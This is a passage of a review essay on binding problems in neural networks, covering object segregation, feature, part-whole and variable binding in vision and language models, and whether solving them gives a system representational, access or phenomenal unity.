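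The most accurate probe multiplied numbers from the two embeddings. For example, suppose one number in each embedding is +1 for patches on one object and −1 for patches on another. The product is then +1 for two patches on the same object and −1 for two on different objects. The sum is 2 or −2 for the same object and 0 for different objects, so no single cut-off separates the two cases. Probes that only added the numbers did much worse on the real embeddings.

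| Network | What it learned to do | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Represent different views of one image alike | 90.2% |
| Supervised transformer | Label photographs | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% |

MAE did little better than the 72.6% baseline, so a transformer's design does not guarantee that it will segregate objects. Its training matters too.

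The ability can also fade in a network's later layers. Li and colleagues showed DINOv2 an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The middle layers distinguished the individual cars, but later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together. In another test, they shuffled the part of each embedding that the probe relied on among the patches. A retrained output layer then outlined individual objects less accurately, and its average overlap with the true outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. This suggests that the information is useful for segmentation, but Li and colleagues do not claim to have shown that binding causes better performance. Their method assumes that the probe cleanly separates binding from other information.

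The overall accuracy also obscures poorer performance on large objects. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested the same kind of probe only on pairs of patches from one object. The probe correctly linked 97.5% of these pairs on the smallest objects but only 61.6% on the largest. The distance between patches explains most of the difference. On large objects in the related network DINOv3, the average probability of a link was 0.74 for patches less than three patches apart and 0.50 for patches more than 22 apart. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points less accurate at separating two objects of the same kind than two objects of different kinds.

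A signal that fades with distance does not partition the image. In a partition, if the giraffe's head is grouped with its neck and its neck with its body, then its head is also grouped with its body. The probe could link each neighbouring pair but fail to link the head to a hoof. To recover the whole giraffe, the network would need a further process that follows the links from patch to patch, much as enhanced firing spreads along an object in Roelfsema's account of the brain.

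Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, investigated which cues the networks use to segregate objects. Each image contained two blobs of identical shape, colour and texture, so similarity could not reveal which patches belonged to which blob. In control images, they broke up the outlines by rotating the patches or rearranging them within each blob. Probes usually did better on the intact blobs, but they also did far better than chance on the scrambled ones, presumably because nearby patches tend to belong together. Tartaglini and Lepori then found attention heads, small components within a layer, that respond when a contour continues from one patch into the next. Disabling these heads often reduced accuracy more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones. The networks therefore seem to use continuous contours along with other cues.

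### Feature binding in vision networks

*The Binding Problem in Vision Models*, a 2025 workshop paper by Huang, Li and colleagues, proposes studying feature binding through the geometry of a network's representations. The embeddings that represent a concept such as red may occupy a subspace, like a plane within a larger space. Principal angles measure the tilt between two subspaces, and an angle of 0° means that they share a direction. The researchers base a binding score on these angles and check it with probes. They also designed pairs of images that contain the same features in different combinations, like the two scenes in the four-unit example. These pairs matter because an angle describes how a network represents red and square in general, not whether it has paired them correctly in a particular scene.

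In their later work on formalizing the binding problem, Huang and colleagues measured binding information in bits. Each image contained 18 objects, drawn from the 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes, so someone who knew which colours and shapes were present would not know which 18 of the 36 combinations were present. The probes also had to work on sets of features that had not appeared together in their training images, so they could not succeed by memorising scenes.

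There were 39.9 bits of uncertainty about the objects. The best probe of DINOv2-Large's single summary embedding for the whole image recovered 19.4 bits (48.5%), while a probe with access to all the patch embeddings recovered 36.8 bits (92.2%). The second probe learned how much weight to give each patch, and when the target object was present, it almost always gave the greatest weight to a patch on that object. In effect, it selected a place and read the colour and shape there, as in Treisman's theory.

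The summary embedding seems to store pairings partly through multiplication. One type of probe used separate weights for each of the 64 possible objects. Another multiplied a reading for colour by a reading for shape, using the same colour reading for every red object. The second type left 24.4 bits of uncertainty, only 2.4 bits more than the first. Smolensky's binding units combine a filler and a role in a similar way.

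Feature binding is harder when objects partly hide each other. When Huang and colleagues raised the camera in computer-generated scenes so that the objects overlapped less, their probes recovered 58.7% of the binding information beyond what the features alone gave, up from 45.0%. Singal found that occlusion had no clear effect on whether the network grouped patches of the same object, after controlling for object size. Occlusion might therefore disrupt feature binding without disrupting segregation. But the two studies used different images, and Huang and colleagues averaged the patch embeddings in this test, which discards much of the information about location.

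### Feature binding in vision-language models

Vision-language models make binding errors even though they generally receive all the patch embeddings, which should make most of the binding information available to them. Declan Campbell and colleagues studied these errors in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) and, according to Huang and colleagues, found that a model described the objects in a scene less accurately as they added more groups of three objects with shared features. Huang and colleagues also report that a model described one cell of a puzzle grid as a triangle with an X inside, combining shapes from neighbouring cells. Such errors became much less common when the researchers supplied each cell as a separate image.

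More recent models do better. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 524 images, nearly all photographs of three to six things of the same kind, such as cars in a row. The 9,580 questions included "What color is the leftmost car?" and "What color is the car to the right of the red car?" An answer counted as misbinding if it was wrong for the object in question but correct for another in the image. The older LLaVA-1.5 misbound on 34.0% of questions, Qwen3-VL-Plus on 9.3% and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 5.8%. Fewer than a third of Gemini's wrong answers were misbindings. Gemini 3.5 Flash is no longer among the strongest models, so its score does not show how well current networks can do.

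Depending on the model, 77% to 85% of the misbindings used a feature of an immediate neighbour. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that neighbouring objects compete. But a model that picked one of the wrong cars at random would pick a neighbour two thirds of the time in a row of three, and about 60% of the time across all the rows in the test. Neighbours seem to cause extra errors, but the effect is smaller than the raw percentages suggest.

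In *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025), Tangtartharakul and Storrs gave vision-language models the kind of tests that clinicians use with patients. A low score on such a test is harder to interpret than a misbinding in Xu and colleagues' study, because a model could also fail by misperceiving a shape or misunderstanding the instructions.

A likely cause of misbinding is that the models represent colours and shapes with reusable codes. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) compared how Qwen2.5-VL represents single objects with two idealised patterns, one in which objects that share a colour or a shape have partly similar codes and one in which every combination has its own code. The model's representations correlated at 0.93 with the first pattern and 0.63 with the second. When the model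 had to find a green T, its attention went mainly to distractors that were green or were Ts.

Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained one version of the model to answer directly and another to write down the coordinates, colour and shape of each object before answering. Both versions were nearly perfect at finding a single target among 50 objects. When the image contained several copies of the target, which should have made the task easier, only the version that listed the objects still did well. They also trained both versions to count objects in images with at most ten, and tested them on images with 11 to 15. The direct version's accuracy fell to zero, while the listing version still counted well. Both versions had more trouble counting objects in real photographs.

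This supports the idea that handling objects one at a time can solve the feature-binding problem. The written list also provides the memory this approach needs. The model's internal attention also changed. In Molmo, which had already learned to point, attention moved to each object as the model wrote its coordinates. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, Molmo became more likely to write the other object's coordinates.

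Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that vision-language models bind features through spatial indices, which identify an object by its location and carry no information about its colour or shape. They traced binding errors to failures of these indices. The indices resemble the pointers that Yu and Lau think the mind needs, except that the indices depend on location.

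### Why location binds well

*A spatial map* (Han and Sereno, 2024) compared location with other attributes that a network could use to match features. Each image contained three items of clothing that differed in kind, brightness and orientation, and each item was in one of nine places. Separate pathways learned to report different attributes, and a final set of layers learned to combine their results.

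The "map" was the order in which each pathway listed its answers. With a location map, both pathways listed the items from top to bottom and left to right. If the brightness pathway output "dark, bright, medium" and the orientation pathway output "up, left, down", the second item was bright and pointed left. With an orientation map, both pathways listed the items by orientation. That order is ambiguous if two items point the same way, so Han and Sereno also ran a version in which no two items in an image shared any attribute.

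In that version, with four kinds of tops as the clothing, the networks reported brightness and orientation correctly 75.2% of the time with a location map. They scored 66.7% with a brightness map, 48.0% with an orientation map and 21.8% with a map based on the kind of clothing. The results for single pathways suggest that location works well as a common order because a pathway that specialises in something else can still encode location. The brightness pathway scored 89.9% when it listed its answers by location but only 49.8% when it listed them by orientation.

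The location map's advantage may be partly due to the networks being convolutional, which means they apply the same detectors at every place and keep the results laid out like the image. The location map was also not always better. When the items were T-shirts, trousers, shoes and bags, the networks reported kind and orientation correctly 37.7% of the time with a location map and 49.6% with an orientation map. Han and Sereno suggest that kind and orientation were not independent, since the sleeves show which way up a T-shirt is and the handle shows which way up a bag is. The exception disappeared when all the items were tops. Han and Sereno limit their claim that location is best to the conditions they simulated.

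### Part-whole binding

The evidence on part-whole binding is much more limited. Singal tested pairs with one patch on a part, such as a mug's handle, and the other on the whole mug. The probe linked these pairs as often as two patches within the whole, and far more often than patches from unrelated objects.

This shows that the network groups the handle with the mug, but not that it represents the handle as part of the mug. The probe gives the same score whichever patch comes first, so it can't distinguish the handle being part of the mug from the mug being part of the handle. The result is therefore better evidence of segregation than of part-whole binding.

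*PARTONOMY* (2025) comes closer, with tasks that require a model to identify an object from its visible parts or find the parts of an object it has identified. But a model might succeed because it has learned that mugs have handles, without working out which handle belongs to which mug. A more direct test would be to show a model a T and an L made of identical bars and ask which bars belong to which letter, but none of these studies does that.

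*Modern GLOM* (Modi and Rawat, 2026) proposes a way for a network to represent a hierarchy of parts. The network would represent a face and its lips as two vectors that can both rotate but always keep the same angle between them, such as 30°. The angle would indicate how the lips relate to the face, even if the face turned. Modi and Rawat leave the quantitative results for a later paper, so this is a proposal about how networks could perform the task.

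### Variable binding in language models

A language model binds variables when it reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and answers "Ann" to the question "Who loves pie?" In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt explained this ability with binding identifiers. As Li and colleagues describe the work, the model adds a small code to its internal activity for a person and for an attribute of that person, such as where they live. If Alice and Shanghai share one code and Bob and Paris share another, swapping the codes on Alice and Bob would lead the model to place Alice in Paris.

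Simply adding patterns failed in Smolensky's example because all the patterns were summed into one total. A language model keeps separate activity for each word, so it can add a code to the activity for "Alice" without mixing it with the codes for other words.

Later researchers concluded that models retrieve bound words mainly by position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this works poorly in longer lists and that models combine position with two other mechanisms. To separate the three, they ran a model on two texts:

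- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The correct answers are "tea" and "pie". The researchers recorded the model's internal state at the end of the second text, just before it retrieved the answer. They copied that state into the model at the same point in the first text and let it finish. The new answer depends on what the copied state specifies.

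| Mechanism | What the copied state specifies | New answer to the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | jam |
| Lexical | The clause containing Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | pie |

The reflexive mechanism is needed because these models process text from left to right. When a model reaches "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it has not yet read "tea", so it can't store anything about tea with Tim. When it reaches "tea", it can store a pointer back to "Tim". To answer "Who loves tea?", it can find "tea", retrieve the pointer and follow it to "Tim".

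In the table, the reflexive answer is also the correct answer to the second text, so the researchers might have copied the answer itself. To rule this out, they changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the first text never mentions. Copying the state did not make the model say "cod", as we would expect if the state contained a pointer to a word that wasn't in the first text. The model did say "cod" when they copied the state from one layer later, after it had retrieved the answer.

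Given lists of 20 clauses, Gemma 2, a small model from Google, relied almost entirely on position for clauses at the beginning and end. For clauses in the middle, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms became more important. Position alone accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers there, and many of the others came from nearby clauses. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched the model's probabilities with an average score of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using only exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating every clause as equally likely (0.50).

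Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same general pattern in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. They also tested Gemma 2 on lists with irrelevant sentences inserted between the clauses. With 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and information about position had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first clause. This might help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

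Copying an internal state gives stronger evidence than a probe because it tests whether the state affects the model's answer. Changing the binding information that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found changes the answer, so van der Velde and de Kamps's objection to synchrony does not apply to it.

### Assignment within one scene or text

These experiments test whether a network assigns things correctly within one image or passage of text, such as a patch to an object, a colour to a car or a food to a person. Most of the questions concern only one assignment at a time, and even the more complicated ones in Xu and colleagues' test relate just two neighbouring objects. A model could answer all of them correctly without using every colour in the row together, or combining the row with anything else it represents, such as an earlier conversation about Ann and her pie. A perfect score would therefore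 not show that the system integrates everything it represents.

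## Which binding problems a network could solve without representational unity

A network could segregate its input, bind features to objects, relate parts to wholes and assign contents to roles without error, and still have contents that it can't use together. The designs below illustrate how this could happen, but they are not models of a brain or of any existing AI system.

Each design has two modules. The sight module receives a video of a red T pushing a blue L. It divides each frame into two letters and a background, assigns red to the T and blue to the L, groups the bars into letters, and represents the T as the pusher and the L as the thing pushed. The sound module receives a recording in which a loud violin copies a tune from a quiet flute. It separates the two instruments, assigns the right loudness to each, groups the notes into tunes, and represents the violin as the copier. Each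 module therefore solves all four computational tasks for its own input. Let P be "a red T is pushing a blue L" and Q be "a loud violin is copying a quiet flute".

### Three ways to wire two modules

Suppose first that the modules have separate outputs. The sight module prints captions on a screen, the sound module speaks through a loudspeaker, and nothing connects the two modules. No part of the network receives both P and Q, so they fail the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of access unity, which requires the same consuming systems to have access to both. They also fail the stricter version and the working test, because nothing in the network has access to P∧Q. A person in the room could read the caption, hear the voice and combine the two, but then only the person would have access to the conjunction.

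One could object that this network is two systems, each perhaps unified in itself. The same question arises about split-brain patients, whose left hand may write "tax" while their voice says "able". But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their hemispheres still integrate emotional experience, and there is evidence that they integrate some sensory information. A network could likewise have an alarm signal that either module can set off and that makes both respond faster. That would give us some reason to call it one system, but P∧Q would still not be available anywhere in it.

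The objection has less force if a single reporter serves both modules. Suppose the reporter connects to one module at a time, stores one mark when it finds P and another when it finds Q, and reports "P and Q" if it has both marks. As in the machine with two logs once it has a memory and a rule, the two contents have the weaker kind of access unity but fail the working test. They have the stricter kind only if applying a rule to stored marks is direct enough for Bayne and Chalmers.

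In the last design, both modules feed a joint layer, and the reporter reads only that layer. The layer has a unit for P, a unit for Q and a unit for P∧Q, and all three update together before the reporter reads any of them. The reporter gets the conjunction in the same step as either conjunct, so the network passes the working test and meets both versions of access unity.

| Wiring | Weaker access unity | Stricter access unity | Working test |
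|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Reporter that polls each module | Passes | Depends on what counts as direct | Fails |
| Joint layer | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The unit for P∧Q does the same calculation as the polling reporter's rule, so a critic might say that it makes an inference too. But the joint layer does the calculation before either content is available for report, while the polling reporter does it afterwards. This difference is fairly small, and the two networks would give the same answers to every question about P and Q. Their timing would differ, because the polling reporter takes longer to reach the conjunction than to reach either half. They would also differ if someone erased the reporter's memory, since the polling reporter could then still report P or Q but no longer both. Correct answers alone therefore can't establish representational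 unity, so researchers have to measure how the system reaches its answers or interfere with the system.

### Why better binding would not help

The modules solve the four tasks equally well in all three designs. Improving them would not help with conjunction, which fails for a different reason than feature binding does. In the four-unit example, someone who knows which colours and shapes are present still lacks one bit of information about which objects are present, whereas someone who knows whether P is true and whether Q is true has all the information needed to determine P∧Q. A network with separate outputs also has this information, but in two unconnected places, and a more accurate sight module would not connect them.

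These networks arguably have not fully solved feature binding, because they do not bind features across the senses. If the T were making the flute sound, a network that solved the problem fully would represent one thing as both red and sounding like a flute. Binding can therefore make some conjunctions directly available. If "one thing is red and sounds like a flute" is directly available, then "something is red and something sounds like a flute" presumably is too.

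But this helps only when the features belong to the same thing. If the T is silent and the flute is off screen, the network has nothing to bind across the senses. A system can attribute every feature correctly without representing which attributions would be wrong, so the network doesn't have to represent that the T is *not* the source of the sound, which would require both contents together. Mary, for example, can bind the warmth to the wheel and the tune to the radio without representing that the tune isn't coming from the wheel.

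### Conjunction without binding

The converse case needs only the four feature units and a reader that reads them all at once. That reader has the conjunction "red is present and square is present", and those for the other five pairs, as directly as it has each content alone. The network therefore passes the working test for everything it represents, even though it can't bind features.

The network doesn't segregate the image either, since each unit responds to its feature anywhere in view. A similar network for sentences could have a unit for each word that switches on when the word occurs. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would turn on the same three units. In both cases, a reader of those units would get "John is mentioned and Mary is mentioned" directly, with no variable binding and no representation of how the words form a phrase. A network can therefore have representational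 unity without solving any of the four tasks.

In Bayne's broader sense of "representational unity", these networks integrate very little, reaching only bare conjunction, the lowest grade of integration. But the narrower sense concerns whether a system can use together the contents it has, and these networks can. Without feature binding, a network just has fewer contents to unify. The four-unit network can't conjoin "there is a red square" with "there is a blue circle" because it has neither of those contents.

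### Why variable binding comes closest

A conjunction has two places, and P∧Q puts one content in each. Variable binding is the general ability to put contents in places. If a network can put any two of its contents in the places of a conjunction and uses the resulting structure directly, it passes the working test for those contents.

None of the other tasks has this form. Segregation produces groups of pixels or sounds. Feature binding attaches properties to things, and part-whole binding attaches things to larger things. Even a part-whole tree that had the whole situation at the top, with the T and the violin both below it, would contain the violin and the flute but not the content *that the violin is copying the flute*. Variable binding can take a whole content as a filler, as it does when people understand "Ann says that the violin is copying the flute".

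The condition about direct use matters as much as the binding. In Smolensky's scheme, suppose the pattern (1, 2) stands for P and (3, 1) for Q, while (1, 1) and (1, −1) stand for the two places of a conjunction. The sum is the same matrix that represented "John loves Mary", with the rows (4, −2) and (3, 1). One kind of reader multiplies the matrix by (1, 1) to recover P and by (1, −1) to recover Q, then infers the conjunction from the two, just as the polling reporter did, even though a single pattern of activity already represented it. Another kind of reader acts on all four numbers at once, and for that reader the conjunction is as direct as either half.

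The example also shows that variable binding provides more structure than a conjunction needs. "Q and P" means the same as "P and Q" but gets a different matrix, with the rows (4, 2) and (3, −1). Variable binding is meant for places that can't be swapped without changing the meaning, such as lover and loved.

The main objection is that a network's variable binding may be confined to one module. The sight module can conjoin any two of its own contents, as in "the T is pushing the L and the L is blue", and the sound module can do the same with its own. If the modules have separate outputs, each passes the working test for its own pairs, but the network still fails it for P and Q. The claim that any content can fill any role leaves open which contents each module receives.

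Variable binding seems sufficient for representational unity only among the contents it covers, and only if some system uses its results directly. A stricter definition could require that any content anywhere in the network be able to fill any place. Solving variable binding would then bring representational unity, provided the network also used the results directly. But this definition makes the connection between the modules part of the task. It also implies that a network that understood every sentence ever written would not have solved variable binding if it were not connected to the microphone.

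### Any pair, but not all ten

Even a joint layer may not be able to hold all of a network's contents at once. Suppose a network has ten contents and a store with four places. Any set of up to four contents fits in the store, but no larger set does. The network could therefore pass the working test for every pair and never have the conjunction of all ten available.

When the store is full, it holds only six of the 45 pairs. Bayne and Chalmers require only that a system be able to use two contents together, so all 45 pairs can count on their definition. Someone who thinks the contents must already be in the store would count six.

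Testing pairs also stops working if the contents in a pair can themselves be conjunctions. Bayne and Chalmers point out that a thesis about every pair implies that conjunctions of conjunctions are accessible too. A network whose store has four places can use A∧B∧C, and it can use D∧E∧F, but using both together would take six. The test is therefore useful only for fairly simple contents, and what counts as simple depends on the store. If each of the ten contents took up three places, the same store could not hold a single pair. A network may therefore have representational unity for some contents and not for others.

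### Combining two facts without writing

Transformers have something like a joint layer for whatever is in their prompt. Attention lets the model draw on many earlier words in one step, so two facts in the prompt can contribute to the same result. Facts from training are in the model's weights, and the model has to retrieve them first. It can do only a limited number of operations before producing the next word. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that models get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back as input.

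Researchers measure what models can do without such notes by asking two-hop questions, which require two facts. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model has to use the facts that John Lennon performed it and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. A two-hop question is harder than a conjunction, because the model can't look up the spouse until it has identified Lennon. An immediate correct answer is therefore good evidence that the model used both facts together, unless it had memorised the answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it never needs the year. Their test leaves out questions whose subject and answer might have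 appeared together in training.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts so that the models could not have memorised the answers. For example, they trained the models on "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models recalled the individual facts and usually answered correctly when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. The researchers also trained one model's earlier layers on the first fact of each pair and its later layers on the second, so that it would reach the facts in the right order, but this didn't help.

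In the same study, models could combine two invented facts without writing out the intermediate steps if both facts were in one training document or in the prompt. They could also often combine an invented fact with one from their original training. For instance, a model trained on the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. The failure therefore depends a lot on how the models learned the facts, and does not show that transformers can't combine stored facts.

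It also doesn't show that the conjunction of the invented facts was unavailable to the model. A closer test would ask for a one-word answer to "Is Russ married to Hay, and was Hay born in Showing?" The question names everyone, so the model could check either fact without knowing the other. If each fact were true half the time, independently of the other, a model that checked only the first would score 75%, and so would one that always answered "no". A much higher score would show that the model was using both facts.

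Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, ran a test that comes fairly close to this. Models had to recall two numbers and add them without writing any steps, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Neither number depends on the other, so the models could retrieve them in either order or at the same time. Gemini 3 Pro answered 89.0% of such questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 85.7%. Gemini got only 60% of two-hop questions right, and GPT-4, a much older model, got 9.7%. The gap between 89% and 60% suggests that much of the difficulty of a two-hop question comes from needing the first fact to find the second, not from using two facts together.

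Models also follow chains of facts much more easily when the facts are in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on chains of facts about real people and works, with reasoning turned off. In one condition, the prompt contained the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 other chains. In the other, the models had to rely on memory, and each was tested only on chains whose individual facts it knew.

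| Where the facts were | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 100% | At least 94% |
| In memory only | 37–64% | Not above 64% |

Accuracy from memory fell to 12% or less with four or more facts. The models could access each fact individually in both conditions, so the difference was in how readily they could use the facts together.

Models sometimes fail to use two contents together even when both are in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a list of connections among 50 to 60 points. The same three models could name a point directly connected to a given one at least 99% of the time, but a point exactly two connections away only 9–40% of the time. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, that had to combine a birth year with a statement that two people were born in the same year. The whole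 problem took seven short sentences, and the best models answered correctly about 50% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Attention allows a model to use two contents in its prompt together, but the model still has to learn to do it.

Newer models can handle longer chains. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, asked two OpenAI models which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. GPT-6 Astra was right in all 20 attempts without any written reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 30%. When the question identified Belgrade only as the last capital downstream on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra's score fell to 20% and Sol's to zero. Subramani wrote only 24 questions and does not present this as a systematic study, but the difference between the models is large.

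### Whether written steps count as inference

Suppose a model can answer the question about Russ only by first writing "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." On one view, the model retrieved one fact, then the other, and inferred the answer from both. It would then be a polling reporter that uses a page as its memory, and it would have no representational unity for these two facts.

The other answer is that writing is a way of retrieving the facts. Once the model has written both sentences, they are part of its input, and Balesni and colleagues found that models can combine facts in a prompt without further steps. Writing would then resemble Mary's turning her attention to the red car, which makes "there is a red car" available to her without inference.

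Both answers seem right, but about different moments. Before the model writes anything, it can access each fact but not the two together. Afterwards it can use them together, for this question and others. Writing therefore produces representational unity for a few contents, but doesn't show that the model had it before. The same would be true of the polling reporter if its memory kept the full contents and some later process could read them together. With only two marks in its memory, it can report that P and Q are both true but can't use them together in any other way.

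A model that writes out no intermediate steps may still go through them internally. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer transformer on two-hop questions about made-up entities. By the fifth layer it had identified the entity that links the two facts, and the later layers used it to find the answer. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) presents similar evidence from a larger model, Gemma 2. If every internal step counted as inference, no transformer would pass the working test, and neither would the network with the joint layer. It is more useful to ask whether the intermediate result was available for report and other uses before the model combined it with anything.

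Some designs make that hard to answer. Zhang and colleagues' transformer failed when it had learned the second fact only in isolation, never as part of a two-hop question. Its later layers had learned only to output answers that earlier layers had found, so they couldn't look up the second fact. Running the same layers twice largely solved this, because the layers that had learned the second fact could look it up on the second run. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, discusses reports that Astra has a design of this general type, and Subramani suspects that this explains its results.

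Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, went further with a family of looped models called Baton. After the first run, Baton passes the linking entity to the second run in the form the model uses for an input word, without writing it out. When trained only on answers, two of Baton's three versions answered almost all the questions, while a standard transformer answered almost none. Anyone who counts written steps as inference should probably count this too, because the second run receives the entity much as it would receive a written word. For representational unity, then, it matters whether a model has to access the two contents separately first, not whether it writes.

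### The verdicts

The table shows whether solving each binding problem guarantees each kind of unity between two contents that a system already has, assuming that some reporting system directly reads whatever the network binds. In the last column, the contents are also assumed to be conscious. "Disputed" means that the answer depends on a contested view.

For a single object, functionalists can say that phenomenal unity is just having the right bound content in the right role, while defenders of integrated information theory require a particular physical structure. The same disagreement applies to conjunctions that a network uses directly. In the last row, Bayne and Chalmers think that people can experience contents together without joint access to them, whereas a follower of Tye could deny this. According to the unity thesis, all of a subject's conscious states are phenomenally unified,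 but this is guaranteed by their belonging to one subject, not by any of the four computational tasks.

| Problem solved | Access unity | Representational unity | Phenomenal unity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segregation | No | No | No |
| Feature binding | Only for features of one object | Only for features of one object | Disputed for one object; no across objects |
| Part-whole binding | Only within one whole | Only within one whole | Disputed within one whole; no across wholes |
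| Variable binding in one module | Only within the module | Only within the module, if it uses conjunctions directly | Disputed within the module; no across modules |
| Variable binding for any contents, with conjunctions used directly | Yes, both versions, up to the limits of capacity | Yes, up to the limits of capacity | Disputed |
| Phenomenal binding | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, by definition |
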